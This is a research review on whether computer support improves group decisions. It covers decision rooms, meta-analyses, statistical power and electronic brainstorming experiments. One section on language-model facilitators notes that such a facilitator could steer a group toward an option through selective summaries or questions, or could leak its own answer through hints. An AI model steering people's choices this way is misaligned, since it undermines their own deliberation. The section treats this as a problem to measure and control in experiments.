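# Does Machine Assistance Improve Group Decisions? Evidence from Group Decision Support Systems to Language-Model Facilitators

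## What group decision support systems are and how decisions are scored

A group decision support system (GDSS) is software that helps a group of people exchange ideas, organise them, rate options or vote. Since the early 1980s, experiments have tested whether groups decide better with a computer's help than without it. The older software improved decisions under some conditions, most clearly for larger groups and for complex or open-ended tasks, but had mixed effects on how members felt about the meeting. Large language models (LLMs) can now join a discussion as facilitators, and researchers who tested them in 2025 and 2026 faced the same difficulties as earlier researchers in defining a better decision and choosing what to compare it with.

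The terms "group support system," "electronic meeting system" and GDSS refer to much the same software. Robichaux (1993) lists all three in *Selection Criteria and Facilitation Training for the Study of Groupware*, a report for NASA.

### The decision room

In the late 1980s a GDSS was usually a room equipped with networked computers. *An Evaluation of Electronic Meeting Systems to Support Strategic Management* (Dennis, Tyran and colleagues, 1990) describes two such rooms at the University of Arizona. The first had a U-shaped table for sixteen people. Many planning meetings were too large for it, so the university added a second room with 24 workstations in two concentric, tiered rows and space for 48 participants. Each workstation was a networked colour microcomputer sunk into the desk. One or two more machines served as the facilitator's console, and at least one large screen at the front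 served as a shared blackboard.

The University of Minnesota began its GDSS research programme in 1985 and worked on a smaller scale. According to *The Minnesota GDSS Research Project* (DeSanctis, Poole and colleagues, 2008), group members sat at a rectangular table, later a horseshoe-shaped one. Each had a terminal and keyboard, and the chairs swivelled and had wheels so that people could turn to face one another. A large monitor at the front showed vote tallies and lists of ideas, and two video cameras recorded the session. The team wrote its software, Software Aided Meeting Management (SAMM), for groups of three to sixteen, and ran its experiments with groups of three to seven. Companies could soon buy such programs too. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Brainstorming Electronically* lists four on sale, including SAMM and Arizona's GroupSystems.

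A session at Arizona commonly moved from generating ideas to voting on them. Participants began with a tool called Electronic Brainstorming, which showed everyone a question, such as how to bring more European tourists to the United States. Each person typed a comment and submitted it, then received a file of other people's comments and added another. Several written discussions therefore ran at once, and all comments were anonymous. The group then used a second tool to reduce the comments to a manageable list, and a voting tool to rate or rank the items. The software turned the votes into graphs and tables, which the members discussed.

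The amount of talking in these meetings varied. Dennis and colleagues distinguish "interactive" meetings, where typing replaces talk, "supported" meetings, where members type and talk, and "chauffeured" meetings, where one person types the group's points onto the shared screen. A study of "GDSS groups" may refer to any of these. The difference matters because people type more slowly than they speak but read faster than they listen, so replacing talk altogether should help mainly when many people have something to contribute.

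The other variable was the human facilitator, who manages how a group discusses without choosing for it. Kraemer and King (1988), in *Computer-Based Systems for Cooperative Work and Group Decision Making*, a survey of American systems, found that the role varied widely. Some facilitators only worked the equipment, produced the displays and wrote up the decisions. Others ran the meeting and led members through each step of a decision technique, though groups tended to take over with practice, and the facilitator became a trainer and troubleshooter. Arizona's facilitators helped draw up the agenda, held the group to it and chaired spoken discussion. In Minnesota, members could run SAMM from its menus themselves. Results from the two laboratories may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the software, since an Arizona result often includes a skilled person's contribution.

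### Levels of support

In *A Foundation for the Study of Group Decision Support Systems* (1987), Gerardine DeSanctis and Brent Gallupe, two of the Minnesota researchers, sorted these systems by how far they intervene in a decision. The paper gave later work much of its vocabulary.

Level 1 systems remove obstacles to communication. They let members enter ideas at the same time, post them anonymously, see them on a common screen and vote.

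Level 2 systems add decision models and structured techniques that a group could hardly carry out by hand in reasonable time. Multi-criteria analysis is a typical one. Members agree on criteria, give each criterion *j* a weight *w<sub>j</sub>*, and score every option *i* on every criterion, which yields scores *s<sub>ij</sub>*. The software then computes a total for each option,

*V<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>j</sub> *w<sub>j</sub>* *s<sub>ij</sub>*,

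and the group can see which option leads and how far the lead depends on the weights. Another Level 2 technique, stakeholder analysis, takes the group through a list of the parties with an interest in a plan, what each of them assumes, and how much each assumption matters.

Level 3 systems use automated facilitation, or an expert system (a program that applies rules drawn from human specialists), to advise the group on which technique to use and how to go about the decision. The aim was to spare members the work of learning the tools. Moez Limayem's research at Minnesota in the early 1990s led to one such system.

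The levels do not determine which systems count as a GDSS. Pinsonneault and Kraemer (1990), in *The effects of electronic meetings on group processes and outcomes*, a review of 28 studies, use the term only for Level 2 and call Levels 1 and 3 "group communication support systems". The first version of SAMM is hard to place in either category. Its builders call it a Level 1 system in *Conflict management and group decision support systems* (1988), but they also built in a standard problem-solving procedure, which looks more like decision support than communication support. Two reviews can therefore reach different conclusions about GDSSs because they classified the same kind of software differently.

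### Process gains and losses

The reason to expect any benefit comes from a simple piece of accounting by the social psychologist Ivan Steiner, who proposed it in 1972:

actual productivity = potential productivity − process losses.

Potential productivity is what a group could achieve if it made full use of its members' knowledge and skill. Process losses are what it loses because members must coordinate or because they hold back. Suppose the five members of a committee together know enough to spot twenty faults in a proposal, but their meeting brings out only twelve, a process loss of eight. Software could help them find some of the missing eight without giving them any new knowledge.

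Meetings can also produce something that no member had beforehand. Robichaux, drawing on 1991 work by Jay Nunamaker and colleagues at Arizona, lists such process gains: a member may combine facts from several colleagues, a group tends to catch errors that the person who proposed an idea misses, and weaker members learn from stronger ones. The right-hand side then becomes potential productivity minus losses plus gains.

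The losses on Robichaux's list have different origins. Some come from taking turns. Five people in a one-hour meeting have twelve minutes each, and while one speaks the others listen, rehearse their own point or forget it (production blocking). Others are social: a subordinate does not criticise the boss, people are too polite to point out a flaw, an acknowledged expert goes unchallenged. And listeners miss or forget much of what they hear. Nunamaker's group proposed features of the software as remedies:

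- Parallel entry: everyone types at once, so nobody has to wait for a turn.
- Anonymity: comments carry no names, so a junior member can attack a senior member's idea.
- A shared record: the system keeps every comment, and members can reread what they missed.
- Imposed structure: an agenda or a set of rules divides the work into steps and makes it harder to settle too early.

Dennis and colleagues point out that each remedy has a drawback. Parallel entry can produce more text than anyone can read. Anonymity makes it easier to coast on others' work and to be rude. An agenda can lower performance in some groups. The theory therefore gives researchers a reason to look for an effect but does not determine whether it is positive or negative, which is why the field has relied so heavily on experiments.

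### Tasks and outcomes

The conclusions an experiment can support about decision quality depend first on the task. Most researchers in the field use the psychologist Joseph McGrath's classification of tasks, and *Distributed Group Support Systems* (Hiltz, Dufner and colleagues, 1996) adopts it for its experiments. Groups may generate ideas or plans, choose an answer where a right one exists (McGrath's "intellective" tasks), or try to agree on a choice where there is no right answer ("preference" tasks).

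The Minnesota laboratory used tasks of each kind. For idea generation, groups brainstormed about campus parking or regional tourism. In the Student Admissions Task, groups chose among university applicants. The experimenters had first trained each participant alone on how the admission criteria related to the university's success, so they could check the group's choice against a correct one. In the Security Measures Task, groups ranked ways of making a campus safer, and a ranking by campus security officers served as the correct answer. The Foundation Task had no correct answer, and members divided a sum of money among six projects that stood for different values. The team used this task repeatedly because it regarded such choices as the hardest that real groups face.

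In one type of right-answer task, the hidden profile, group members hold different facts and can find the best option only by pooling them.

Across these tasks, studies report some or all of the following outcomes.

| Outcome | What researchers record |
|---|---|
| Decision quality | How near the choice comes to a known right answer, or how outside experts rate it |
| Number of ideas | A count of separate ideas, often with judges' ratings of how good they are |
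| Time | Minutes in the laboratory, or days for groups that work apart, until the group decides |
| Equality of participation | How evenly members share the comments, or the influence on the result |
| Consensus | How closely members' own choices match after the meeting, and how far that differs from before |
| Satisfaction | Questionnaire answers about the process, the decision or both |

Only the first row bears directly on whether a group decided well, since members can agree on a bad option or dislike a meeting that led to a good one. Some studies also report "perceived quality", the members' own opinion of their decision, which Minnesota measured with a thirteen-item questionnaire. Perceived quality is evidence of the members' confidence, so it belongs with satisfaction.

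The early literature covers the first row least well. *An Assessment of GDSS Methodology* (Fjermestad and Hiltz, 1996) examined 122 published experiments and found the tasks heavily clustered in brainstorming and preference, where decisions are hard to score objectively. Over 90% of the experiments used students, only 4% used groups that existed before the study, and most groups had five members or fewer. In 62% of the tasks, the group took less than an hour in total to learn the software, get used to one another and reach a decision. These conditions are very different from those of a standing committee with a history, a budget and a month to decide.

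### Comparison groups

A decision-quality score means little without another score to compare it with, and researchers can choose among several comparisons. Usually, they compare groups using a GDSS with groups that do the same task by talking in a room. This design makes it hard to separate the effect of the software from the effect of the procedure that comes with it, such as listing ideas before judging them. A group could follow the same procedure with a pen and a flip chart.

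To separate the effect of the software from that of its procedure, DeSanctis and colleagues compared three kinds of group. Baseline groups received only the task, Manual groups followed the software's steps on paper, and the remaining groups used the GDSS. In an invented example, Baseline groups score 50 on a right-answer task, Manual groups 60 and GDSS groups 63. Comparing only the Baseline and GDSS groups would make the computer appear to add 13 points, but 10 of those come from the procedure, which groups can follow on paper.

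The Minnesota team could not compare Level 2 tools with the same techniques done by hand, because the manual versions would have taken members too long. It compared them with simpler software instead, so its studies can rank the two kinds of computer support but cannot separate the effect of the technique from the effect of the computer. Hiltz and colleagues raise a related problem with decision rooms, which combine a new medium (typing) with new tools (lists, votes), so a comparison with an ordinary meeting changes both at once.

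For idea generation, a stricter comparison is the nominal group, in which the same number of people work alone and the experimenter pools their lists and removes duplicates. This approximates potential productivity in Steiner's sense, because nobody waits for a turn or worries about a colleague's opinion. A GDSS group that does better than a talking group but worse than a nominal group has recovered part of the loss caused by meeting, but its members might have done better working alone.

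On tasks with a right answer, the score of the group's best member serves as a similar benchmark. If five people score 40, 50, 55, 60 and 80 individually and their group answer scores 70, the group has beaten its average member (57) by thirteen points but fallen ten short of its best. The same meeting can therefore look like a success or a failure, depending on which comparison is reported. Both comparisons require collecting each member's answer before the discussion, which the Minnesota protocol did for some tasks. The best-member standard is harsh because a real group seldom knows in advance which member is right. It is also partly unfair because the top score among several people depends to some extent on luck.

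Field researchers often have no control group. For their study of seventeen organisations, Dennis and colleagues could not find matching planning groups that had met without computers, so their benchmark was the average rating that 202 other planning units had given their own systems in an earlier survey. The two sets of organisations may have differed in many ways.

The Minnesota researchers, however, let groups use the software as they saw fit, or hardly at all, because they wanted to study how people adapt a tool to their own habits. They acknowledge that this probably made the benefits look smaller than they would have been with full use. Their averages therefore estimate the effect of offering a group the software, which is arguably what an organisation deciding whether to buy it would want to know.

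### What an LLM facilitator can do

Every system described so far treated comments as text to store, sort, count and display. A 1988 program could report that eleven people had ranked option B first, but it could not detect that two of them had done so for contradictory reasons, or that a comment in the fourth file ruled the option out. The members or the human facilitator had to notice such things. Even automated guidance at Level 3 dealt only with the choice and order of techniques, and left the argument to the group.

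An LLM facilitator takes the group's discussion as input and writes a response. It can summarise the case for each option, ask a member to expand on a fact that nobody took up, or point out that the group has not yet discussed cost. This addresses what Steiner would call a process loss, in which nobody uses information that is on everyone's screen. Parallel entry and a shared record do not reduce this loss and may make it worse.

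The same ability complicates the scoring. A summary leaves things out and a question draws attention to one option over another, so an LLM facilitator can influence which option the group chooses, whether or not anyone intends it (steering). Human facilitators can do this too, but a voting tool that only adds up numbers has far less scope to do so. On a task with a right answer, the model may also be able to solve the problem alone and reveal the solution through its questions. The group's score could then improve because of the hint rather than because its members discussed the problem better.

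Researchers can check for this by recording the model's answers when it works alone and testing whether groups do better. They can also give some groups a fixed set of prompts written before the discussion, such as "Has everyone shared what they know?", following the logic of Minnesota's Manual groups. If the fixed prompts work as well as the model's, the benefit comes from prompting a group at all, not from the model's ability to respond to the discussion.

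## Pooled results from about 200 laboratory experiments

By mid-1998 researchers had published roughly 200 controlled experiments on computer-supported group decisions, and several reviewers had tried to summarise the results. Some took a vote count, which tallies how many comparisons favoured the software, how many favoured groups without it and how many found no reliable difference. Others did a meta-analysis, which converts each experiment's result into an effect size (the size of the difference on a common scale) and averages these. The vote counts mostly show no difference, while the meta-analyses of decision-room software mostly show better but slower decisions. Much of this disagreement arises because the experiments were small, and some because reviewers pooled different kinds of software.

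### Vote counts

The largest count comes from *An assessment of group support systems experimental research* (Fjermestad and Hiltz, 1998), which covers about 200 experiments published between 1970 and June 1998 (dates from the conference version, Fjermestad and Hiltz, 1999). Fjermestad and Hiltz broke these experiments into 1,582 hypotheses, each pairing something the experimenters varied, such as the communication medium, with something they measured, such as decision time. The usual result of comparing a GDSS with face-to-face groups was "no difference". Only 16.6% of these comparisons favoured the GDSS, which they called disappointing.

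That percentage doesn't show how often the software made things worse. *In GSS Research How Many Groups per Treatment Condition Are Enough?* (Fjermestad, 1998) gives the full breakdown for an earlier version of the same database, which held 178 experiments. It sorts 860 comparisons by the number of groups in each experimental condition.

| Groups per condition | Comparisons | GDSS better | No difference | Face to face better |
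|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 50 | 6 | 35 | 9 |
| 4 to 6 | 269 | 39 | 208 | 22 |
| 7 to 10 | 200 | 39 | 125 | 36 |
| 11 or more | 341 | 60 | 213 | 68 |
| All | 860 | 144 | 581 | 135 |

The software often makes a difference, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse, even though wins and losses nearly cancel out. If it had no effect, and researchers used the customary 5% threshold for significance, chance alone would produce about 21 wins and 21 losses in 860 comparisons. The actual number of each is more than six times as high.

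Part of the reason is that the count combines different kinds of outcomes. If a GDSS group makes a better choice but takes twenty minutes longer, the experiment adds one result in favour and one against. The results are also not independent. The 1,582 hypotheses come from about 200 experiments, so each experiment contributes about eight results on average, all from the same few groups of people.

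Results also depended on the type of task. Out of 323 comparisons on idea-generation tasks, GDSS groups did better in 49 and worse in 21. Out of 321 comparisons on decision-making tasks, they did better in 64 and worse in 63. This vote count gives some support for using the software to produce ideas and almost none, on balance, for using it to choose between options.

*An analysis of communication mode in group support systems research* (Fjermestad, 2004) is a later count, covering 145 experiments that varied how groups communicated. In it, 29.2% of the results favoured the GDSS over face-to-face meetings, compared with 16.6% in the earlier count. The share was 39.6% for idea generation in decision rooms and highest, at 46.4%, for groups that worked on decisions online and at different times. "No difference" was still the most common result. The gap between 16.6% and 29.2% shows how much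 a vote count depends on which experiments and comparisons it includes, and neither percentage measures how much better the decisions were.

### Meta-analyses

A meta-analysis analyzes each outcome separately, so a gain in quality cannot offset a loss of time. McLeod published one of the first on this software in 1992. Benbasat and Lim's 1993 review covered 31 experiments, and Fjermestad and Hiltz described it as the most comprehensive before their own. *A Meta-Analysis of Effectiveness, Efficiency, and Participant Satisfaction in Group Support Systems* (Dennis, Haley and Vandenberg, 1996) covered only groups that met in the same room. *Computer-Mediated Communication and Group Decision Making* (Baltes, Dickson and colleagues, 2002) compared face-to-face groups with groups that communicated through computers.

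The table sets their main results beside those of Fjermestad's 2004 count.

| Review | Computer-supported groups did better on | Face-to-face groups did better on |
|---|---|---|
| McLeod, 1992 | Decision quality, equality of participation | Time |
| Benbasat and Lim, 1993 | Decision quality, number of alternatives, equality of participation | Time, consensus, satisfaction |
| Dennis and colleagues, 1996 | Decision quality, number of ideas | Time |
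| Baltes and colleagues, 2002 | None of the main outcomes | Decision quality, time, satisfaction |
| Fjermestad, 2004 | Decision quality, depth of analysis, equality of participation | Time, consensus, perceived quality |

All five reviews found that computer-supported groups took longer than face-to-face groups, and four found that they made better decisions. The reviews that examined consensus found that members of computer-supported groups agreed less at the end.

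The results for satisfaction differ. Benbasat and Lim found lower satisfaction, Dennis and colleagues found no effect, and Fjermestad reported both higher satisfaction than with "manual methods" and no difference from face-to-face groups. Fjermestad's two results may reflect different comparison groups, like Minnesota's Manual and Baseline groups.

In *A meta-analytic investigation of virtuality and information sharing in teams*, Mesmer-Magnus, DeChurch and colleagues (2011) noted that earlier reviews conflicted on both decision quality and communication. McLeod and Baltes disagreed about decision quality. On communication, Fjermestad found that face-to-face teams reported communicating better, while a 2005 meta-analysis by Rains found that GDSS groups produced more unique ideas. Fjermestad and Rains measured different things, so both could be right, but the conflict over decision quality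 is harder to reconcile.

### Why small experiments miss real effects

In this research the group is the unit of analysis. Five people who make one decision together provide one score, so an experiment with 100 participants may have only 20 data points. A test that needs 80 groups of five requires 400 people, according to a 1989 calculation by DeSanctis that Fjermestad cites, and few laboratories could recruit that many.

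For example, suppose that groups get scores out of 100 for decision quality, that scores within each condition have a standard deviation of 10 points, and that a GDSS truly adds 5 points on average. Researchers conventionally call this gain of half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.5) a medium effect. An experimenter runs ten groups with the software and ten without.

With so few groups, the two averages will differ by chance alone. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary if the experimenter repeated the study many times, is

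10 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 4.5 points.

With twenty groups, a difference is significant at the 5% level in the usual test only if it is at least 2.1 standard errors, or about 9.4 points. Because the true gain is 5 points, the experimenter will report a benefit only if chance adds at least 4.4 points, which happens in about 19% of such experiments (this percentage is the *power* of the test). In the other 81%, the published result is "no difference", even though the software produces the supposed 5-point gain.

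The same calculation for other sizes of experiment, with groups of five and the same medium effect, gives these figures.

| Groups per condition | People needed (two conditions) | Chance of detecting the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 11% |
| 10 | 100 | 19% |
| 20 | 200 | 34% |
| 40 | 400 | 60% |
| 64 | 640 | 80% |

Now suppose that twenty laboratories each run the ten-group experiment. A vote count would show about four results in favour of the software and sixteen of no difference, and a reader would reasonably conclude that it seldom helps. A meta-analysis would average the twenty results, which cuts the standard error from 4.5 points to about 1, so a gain of 5 points would stand out clearly. The two methods can therefore disagree about the same evidence, and in such a case the meta-analysis is right.

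In the example, a benefit is statistically significant only if the observed gain is at least 9.4 points, nearly twice the true gain. If journals prefer significant results, the published experiments will exaggerate the effect, and so will a meta-analysis that averages them.

Low power also cannot explain all of the vote counts. If the GDSS had a true medium benefit in every experiment, then with seven to ten groups per condition, about 19% of the comparisons should have significantly favoured the GDSS, and 39 of 200 did. But face-to-face groups should have come out significantly ahead in only about one comparison in a thousand, and they did in 36 of 200, so some of the true effects must have been negative.

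Larger experiments support the same conclusion. Wins outnumbered losses by 39 to 22 among experiments with four to six groups per condition, but trailed by 60 to 68 among those with eleven or more. If small samples had been hiding benefits, wins would have pulled further ahead as the number of groups increased.

Fjermestad concluded that studies with fewer than seven groups per condition are less likely to find positive effects. His most striking evidence is on idea generation, where the share of comparisons favouring computer support was 9.1% with four to six groups and 32.9% with seven to ten, but only 11.8% with eleven or more. Since a larger sample cannot reduce power, the middle category probably contains a few unusually successful experiments, each contributing several comparisons. The middle category's share was 37.0% for decision-room systems alone, and the corresponding figure in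 the count of 200 experiments was 29.0%.

Fjermestad proposed calling studies with fewer than seven groups per condition exploratory and letting them use a 10% significance threshold. With six groups per condition and a medium effect, this would raise power only from about 12% to 21%, while doubling the false-positive rate. Recruiting more groups or pooling results across laboratories would raise power far more.

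### Chat and decision rooms

The reviews that found better decisions had mainly studied systems with tools for listing, organising and voting, often used in a room where members could also talk. Baltes and colleagues examined groups that communicated by computer, and in many of those experiments the computer provided little more than a text channel. Text alone removes the voice and quick back-and-forth of a meeting and does not necessarily add any structure.

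In an experiment for the US Air Force, *Information Sharing in Face-to-Face, Teleconferencing, and Electronic Chat Groups* (Graetz, Kimble and colleagues, 1997), four-person groups completed a hidden-profile task in which they ranked three proposals for a fictional weapon system against ten criteria. Telephone groups did best. Groups that used electronic chat made significantly fewer correct decisions than groups that met in person or by telephone, took longer and reported a heavier mental workload.

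The researchers had expected chat to cause trouble. Typing takes effort, so people leave out the short signals ("right", "got it") that tell a speaker a fact has been understood. Everyone can also type at once, so members may miss a message while writing their own. Typing at the same time helps when a group needs many separate ideas, but it makes it harder for members to follow one argument together.

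However, Fjermestad's most favourable category in 2004 was online groups making decisions at different times. Like chat groups, they did not share a room, but they had hours or days to read and think, whereas chat groups had to keep up with a moving screen. Treating every kind of text communication as one technology would therefore be a mistake.

### Student teams and working teams

The meta-analyses also rely heavily on student groups. Purvanova and Kenda (2022), in *The impact of virtuality on team effectiveness in organizational and non-organizational teams*, calculated that 76% to 100% of the studies in earlier meta-analyses of virtual teams involved short-lived student teams. They then analysed 73 samples from organisations separately from 109 samples from classrooms and laboratories. They studied "virtuality", the extent to which a team depends on communication technology or works from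 different places, so their results are more relevant to chat and remote work than to decision rooms.

Their effect sizes are correlations between virtuality and each outcome, corrected for unreliable measurement. A negative number means that more virtual teams did worse.

| Outcome | Classroom and laboratory teams | Teams in organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.13 (35 samples) | 0.05 (3 samples) |
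| Earnings | −0.24 (12) | 0.13 (4) |
| Team's rating of its own performance | −0.12 (29) | −0.03 (15) |
| Cohesion | −0.19 (31) | −0.03 (18) |
| Satisfaction with project or task | −0.17 (20) | −0.02 (11) |

All the figures in the middle column differ significantly from zero, but none of those in the right-hand column do. The losses are small. If half the teams in a study are virtual and half meet in person, a correlation of −0.13 corresponds to a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen face-to-face team would then beat a randomly chosen virtual one about 57% of the time.

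Accuracy is the most relevant row for decision quality, but the evidence there for a difference between the two kinds of team is weak. The figure for organisations comes from only three samples, and the difference between 0.05 and −0.13 was not statistically significant. The evidence is stronger when Purvanova and Kenda combine accuracy, earnings and process improvements into one category, where the figures are −0.16 for classroom and laboratory teams and 0.07 for organisations.

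Results varied a good deal with how long the teams lasted. On the combined category, the correlation was −0.21 for teams that worked together for between 25 minutes and three hours (typically one hour), zero for teams that lasted from ten days to four months, and 0.07 for longer-standing teams. People may need time to learn how to work through a new medium. Organisations may also let teams work remotely where the work suits it, which would hide any harm in the organisational figures. Correlations alone cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

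Time to adapt also matters for the older experiments, since most of their tasks ended within an hour. Their pooled averages come from people using an unfamiliar tool with unfamiliar colleagues.

### When the software helps more

An overall average can hide the conditions under which a tool works well or fails. Reviewers call these conditions moderators, and group size is the one with the most consistent support. Dennis and colleagues found in 1996 that the software helped large groups significantly more than small ones, for which it had few benefits. An experiment that compared groups of 3, 9 and 18 members found that both performance and satisfaction rose with size. Fjermestad and Hiltz reported in 1996 that every other study that varied group size found the same advantage for larger groups. The reason is probably production blocking, which hinders a group of 18 far more than a group of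 3.

Dennis and Wixom (2001), in *Investigating the Moderators of the Group Support Systems Use with Meta-Analysis*, tested five moderators together.

- **Type of tool.** Decision quality was higher with Level 2 systems (decision models) than with Level 1 systems (communication only). The number of ideas did not differ.
- **Facilitation.** Groups with a facilitator who guided the process made better decisions and were more satisfied with the process.
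- **Group size.** Larger groups needed less time and were more satisfied with the process.
- **Location.** Virtual teams made worse decisions than teams that used a GDSS in the same room, but produced as many ideas.
- **Task.** Members were more satisfied with the process when generating ideas than when making decisions.

The result on location matches the finding of Baltes and colleagues. It also suggests why studies of remote groups and studies of decision rooms can find opposite effects on decision quality but similar effects on ideas.

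These comparisons between experiments are weaker evidence than the experiments themselves, because researchers randomly assigned groups to use the software but did not randomly assign laboratories to use a facilitator. Facilitated sessions were standard at Arizona, which also had larger rooms and its own software, so an apparent effect of facilitation could partly be due to other features of that laboratory. The finding on group size is more reliable because researchers also varied size within single experiments. Two experiments varied task complexity in the same way and found that the software improved decision quality and depth of analysis more as tasks became more complex.

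*Did task type matter in the use of decision room group support systems?* (1998) pooled 28 experiments. The software had a bigger advantage in communication, satisfaction and speed when groups were generating ideas, but its effects on decision quality and participation did not depend on the type of task.

### The Fit-Appropriation Model

In their 1996 meta-analysis, Dennis and colleagues tested a more specific factor than task type, which was whether the way a group worked matched its task. They counted purely electronic communication as a match for idea generation, and a mixture of electronic and spoken communication as a match for decision-making. The software improved decision quality and the number of ideas significantly more in groups with a match. This may explain why task type alone did not predict decision quality, since how well a group does on a decision task with a GDSS can depend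 on whether its members can also talk.

Dennis later helped develop this idea into the Fit-Appropriation Model, in which the effect of a GDSS depends on two conditions. The first is *fit*, meaning that the software provides the kind of support the task needs. Some tasks mainly need communication support, such as parallel entry and anonymity, while others need help with processing information, such as a tool that combines scores on several criteria. The second is *appropriation support*, which helps members use the software in their meeting as intended. It can come from training, a facilitator, or software that restricts what members can do, for example by keeping the voting screen closed until everyone has listed criteria.

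A brainstorming tool would be a poor fit for a hiring committee choosing among four candidates, because the committee already has its options and needs to weigh them. A multi-criteria tool would fit better, but the members might ignore the weights, enter arbitrary scores and then argue as usual. Under the model, the committee should benefit reliably only if it has a suitable tool and some help using it.

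When the model's developers sorted earlier experiments by these conditions, groups that had both fit and appropriation support produced more ideas, took less time and were more satisfied than groups without a GDSS. Fit had the most influence on decision quality and the number of ideas, while appropriation support mainly affected time and satisfaction with the process. Every general review, by contrast, had found that the software slowed groups down.

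One objection is that reviewers may judge "fit" after they know the results. If they can look at a failed experiment and decide that the tool was wrong for the task, the model will explain any outcome and predict none. The 1996 rule is partly protected from this because anyone can apply it from a description of the method, by checking whether the group made a decision and whether its members could talk. But the reviewers already knew the literature when they wrote the rule, and some of them had run the experiments, so sorting those studies by the rule can show only that the rule is consistent with them. To test whether it predicts anything, researchers must classify the tools first and then collect new data.

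Fuller and Dennis (2009), in *Does Fit Matter?*, ran such a test with teams that repeated their tasks over two days. At first, as the model predicted, teams with poorly fitting technology performed worse than teams with a better fit. By the end of the two days, fit no longer predicted performance, because those teams had improvised and caught up while the others had stayed at the same level.

Fit predicted performance in advance, which answers the charge that it is only a label. But Fuller and Dennis concluded that such models are probably not useful beyond a team's first use of a technology, and this is hard to dismiss as a rival's criticism because one of them helped develop the model. Nearly all of the experiments in the earlier reviews measured that first use. An organisation choosing software for a committee that meets every month should therefore give less weight to the pooled differences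 between tools than their size would suggest, and more to whether the committee will have the time and freedom to adapt.

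## Experiments on generating ideas

The vote counts of study results favoured the software most clearly when groups were producing ideas. Those studies compared it with groups talking face to face, which psychologists have known since the 1950s do badly at this task. Nominal groups, whose members work alone before their ideas are pooled, do better, and experiments have not shown that electronic brainstorming outperforms them at the size of most committees.

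The advertising executive Alex Osborn popularised brainstorming, with rules to aim for as many ideas as possible, welcome wild ones, build on other people's and criticise nothing. In 1957 he wrote that the average person can think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Taylor, Berry and Block tested this a year later by giving people twelve minutes to brainstorm, either alone or in groups of four. They pooled the ideas of people who had worked alone to form "nominal groups" of four, which produced nearly twice as many different ideas as the real groups. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) listed 22 experiments of this kind. Nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them, and the other four, all with groups of two, showed no difference.

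### Why talking groups produce fewer ideas

Diehl and Stroebe ran four experiments to decide between three explanations. The first was production blocking, in which members must wait while someone else speaks. The second was evaluation apprehension, a fear of being judged that may lead people to keep their odder ideas to themselves. The third was free riding, the temptation to let others do the work when the experimenter will see only the group's total. Participants spoke their ideas into microphones for 15 minutes, and assistants counted the ideas after removing repeats.

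To test for free riding, Diehl and Stroebe told some of 48 schoolboys that each boy's output would be compared with another person's, and told the rest that only the pooled output of four people would be compared. Individual comparison raised the output of real groups from about 24 ideas to 32, and that of nominal groups from about 65 to 84. Nominal groups therefore produced more than two and a half times as many ideas as real groups under both instructions.

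Fear of judgement also reduced output. Students who worked alone had about 63 ideas for improving life in the suburbs. The number fell to about 31 when the experimenters said that judges were listening behind a one-way mirror, and to about 37 when they said that psychology classes would watch a videotape. If this fear explained the poor results of groups, adding judges should hurt people working alone more than people in groups, who already face an audience. A third experiment found no reliable sign of that, but it had only two groups in each of its eight conditions, and Diehl and Stroebe acknowledged that the small sample might have hidden an effect.

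Nobody can remove blocking from an ordinary conversation, so the fourth experiment imposed it on people in separate rooms. Each student sat in front of four lights, one for each group member, and each light came on when its member spoke. Some students could speak only when all the lights were off, while others could ignore them. The topic was how to reduce unemployment in Germany.

| Condition | Different ideas per four people |
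|---|---|
| Talking together in one room | 55.67 |
| Separate rooms, waiting for a turn, hearing one another | 37.67 |
| Separate rooms, waiting for a turn, not hearing one another | 45.67 |
| Separate rooms, free to speak at any time | 102.67 |
| Working alone | 106.00 |

Having to wait cut output by more than half, even for people who could not hear anyone else and so had little reason to fear being judged. The experiment had just three groups per condition, but the difference between waiting and not waiting was large, accounting for 96% of the variation between conditions. The differences among the three waiting conditions were not statistically reliable, so the experiment cannot show whether hearing other people's ideas helped or hindered.

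Six people who share a 30-minute discussion have five minutes each to speak. Typing gives each of them the full 30, but this sixfold difference overstates the benefit. In Diehl and Stroebe's experiment, four people who could speak freely had four times as much speaking time as a group but produced only about twice as many ideas. Talk filled only 73% of the group sessions. In the first experiment, groups had voiced more than 90% of their ideas after 10 to 12 of the 15 minutes.

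The harm therefore seems to come from the interruption as well as the lack of time. People can hold only a few ideas in mind at once, so holding one until a colleague finishes leaves less capacity to think of the next. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx tested this account in *Production blocking and idea generation*, using three experiments that simulated blocking for people working alone at computers. They found that delays between having an idea and expressing it interfere with thinking. Diehl and Stroebe had already suggested letting group members write their ideas down, which electronic brainstorming allows everyone to do.

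### Typing against talking

Gallupe, Bastianutti and Cooper (1991), in *Unblocking Brainstorms*, used a 2 × 2 design to compare electronic with non-electronic brainstorming and interacting with nominal groups. Electronic groups produced more ideas than non-electronic groups. Interacting and nominal groups did not differ in the number of ideas, but interacting groups felt better about the process.

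For thirty years, interacting groups had done worse than nominal groups, whose members work alone, so finding no difference was progress. But the result averages over typing and talking, so it does not isolate the comparison that matters most to a buyer of the software, between people typing together and people typing alone. Finding no difference also does not show that interaction helps.

*Electronic Brainstorming and Group Size* (Gallupe, Dennis and colleagues, 1992) reports two experiments, one with 120 undergraduates at Queen's University in Ontario, in groups of 2, 4 and 6, and another with 144 at the University of Arizona, in groups of 6 and 12. If the sizes had equal numbers of groups, there were ten groups of each size in Ontario and eight in Arizona. Every group brainstormed both by typing and by talking, in varied order, so each served as its own control, which removes much of the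 noise that makes small experiments unreliable. The larger groups produced more unique ideas and more high-quality ideas when they typed than when they talked. The two methods differed less in the smaller groups.

This is what we would expect from blocking. An article in MIT Sloan Management Review reported gains ranging from 25–50% for groups of four to nearly 200% for groups of twelve, across five studies with more than 800 people. The article, written by people who had run such studies themselves, also recommended electronic brainstorming over nominal groups.

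The figures they gave do not support that recommendation for small groups. Diehl and Stroebe's talking groups of four produced about 56 ideas. A gain of 25–50% would raise that to 70–84, still well below the 106 that four people produced working separately. The calculation is rough because it combines experiments with different topics and procedures, but it suggests that software can greatly improve on a meeting and still yield fewer ideas than people working alone. Stroebe and Diehl reviewed the remedies for blocking that researchers had tried and concluded that even the best had only raised people in groups to the level they would have reached individually.

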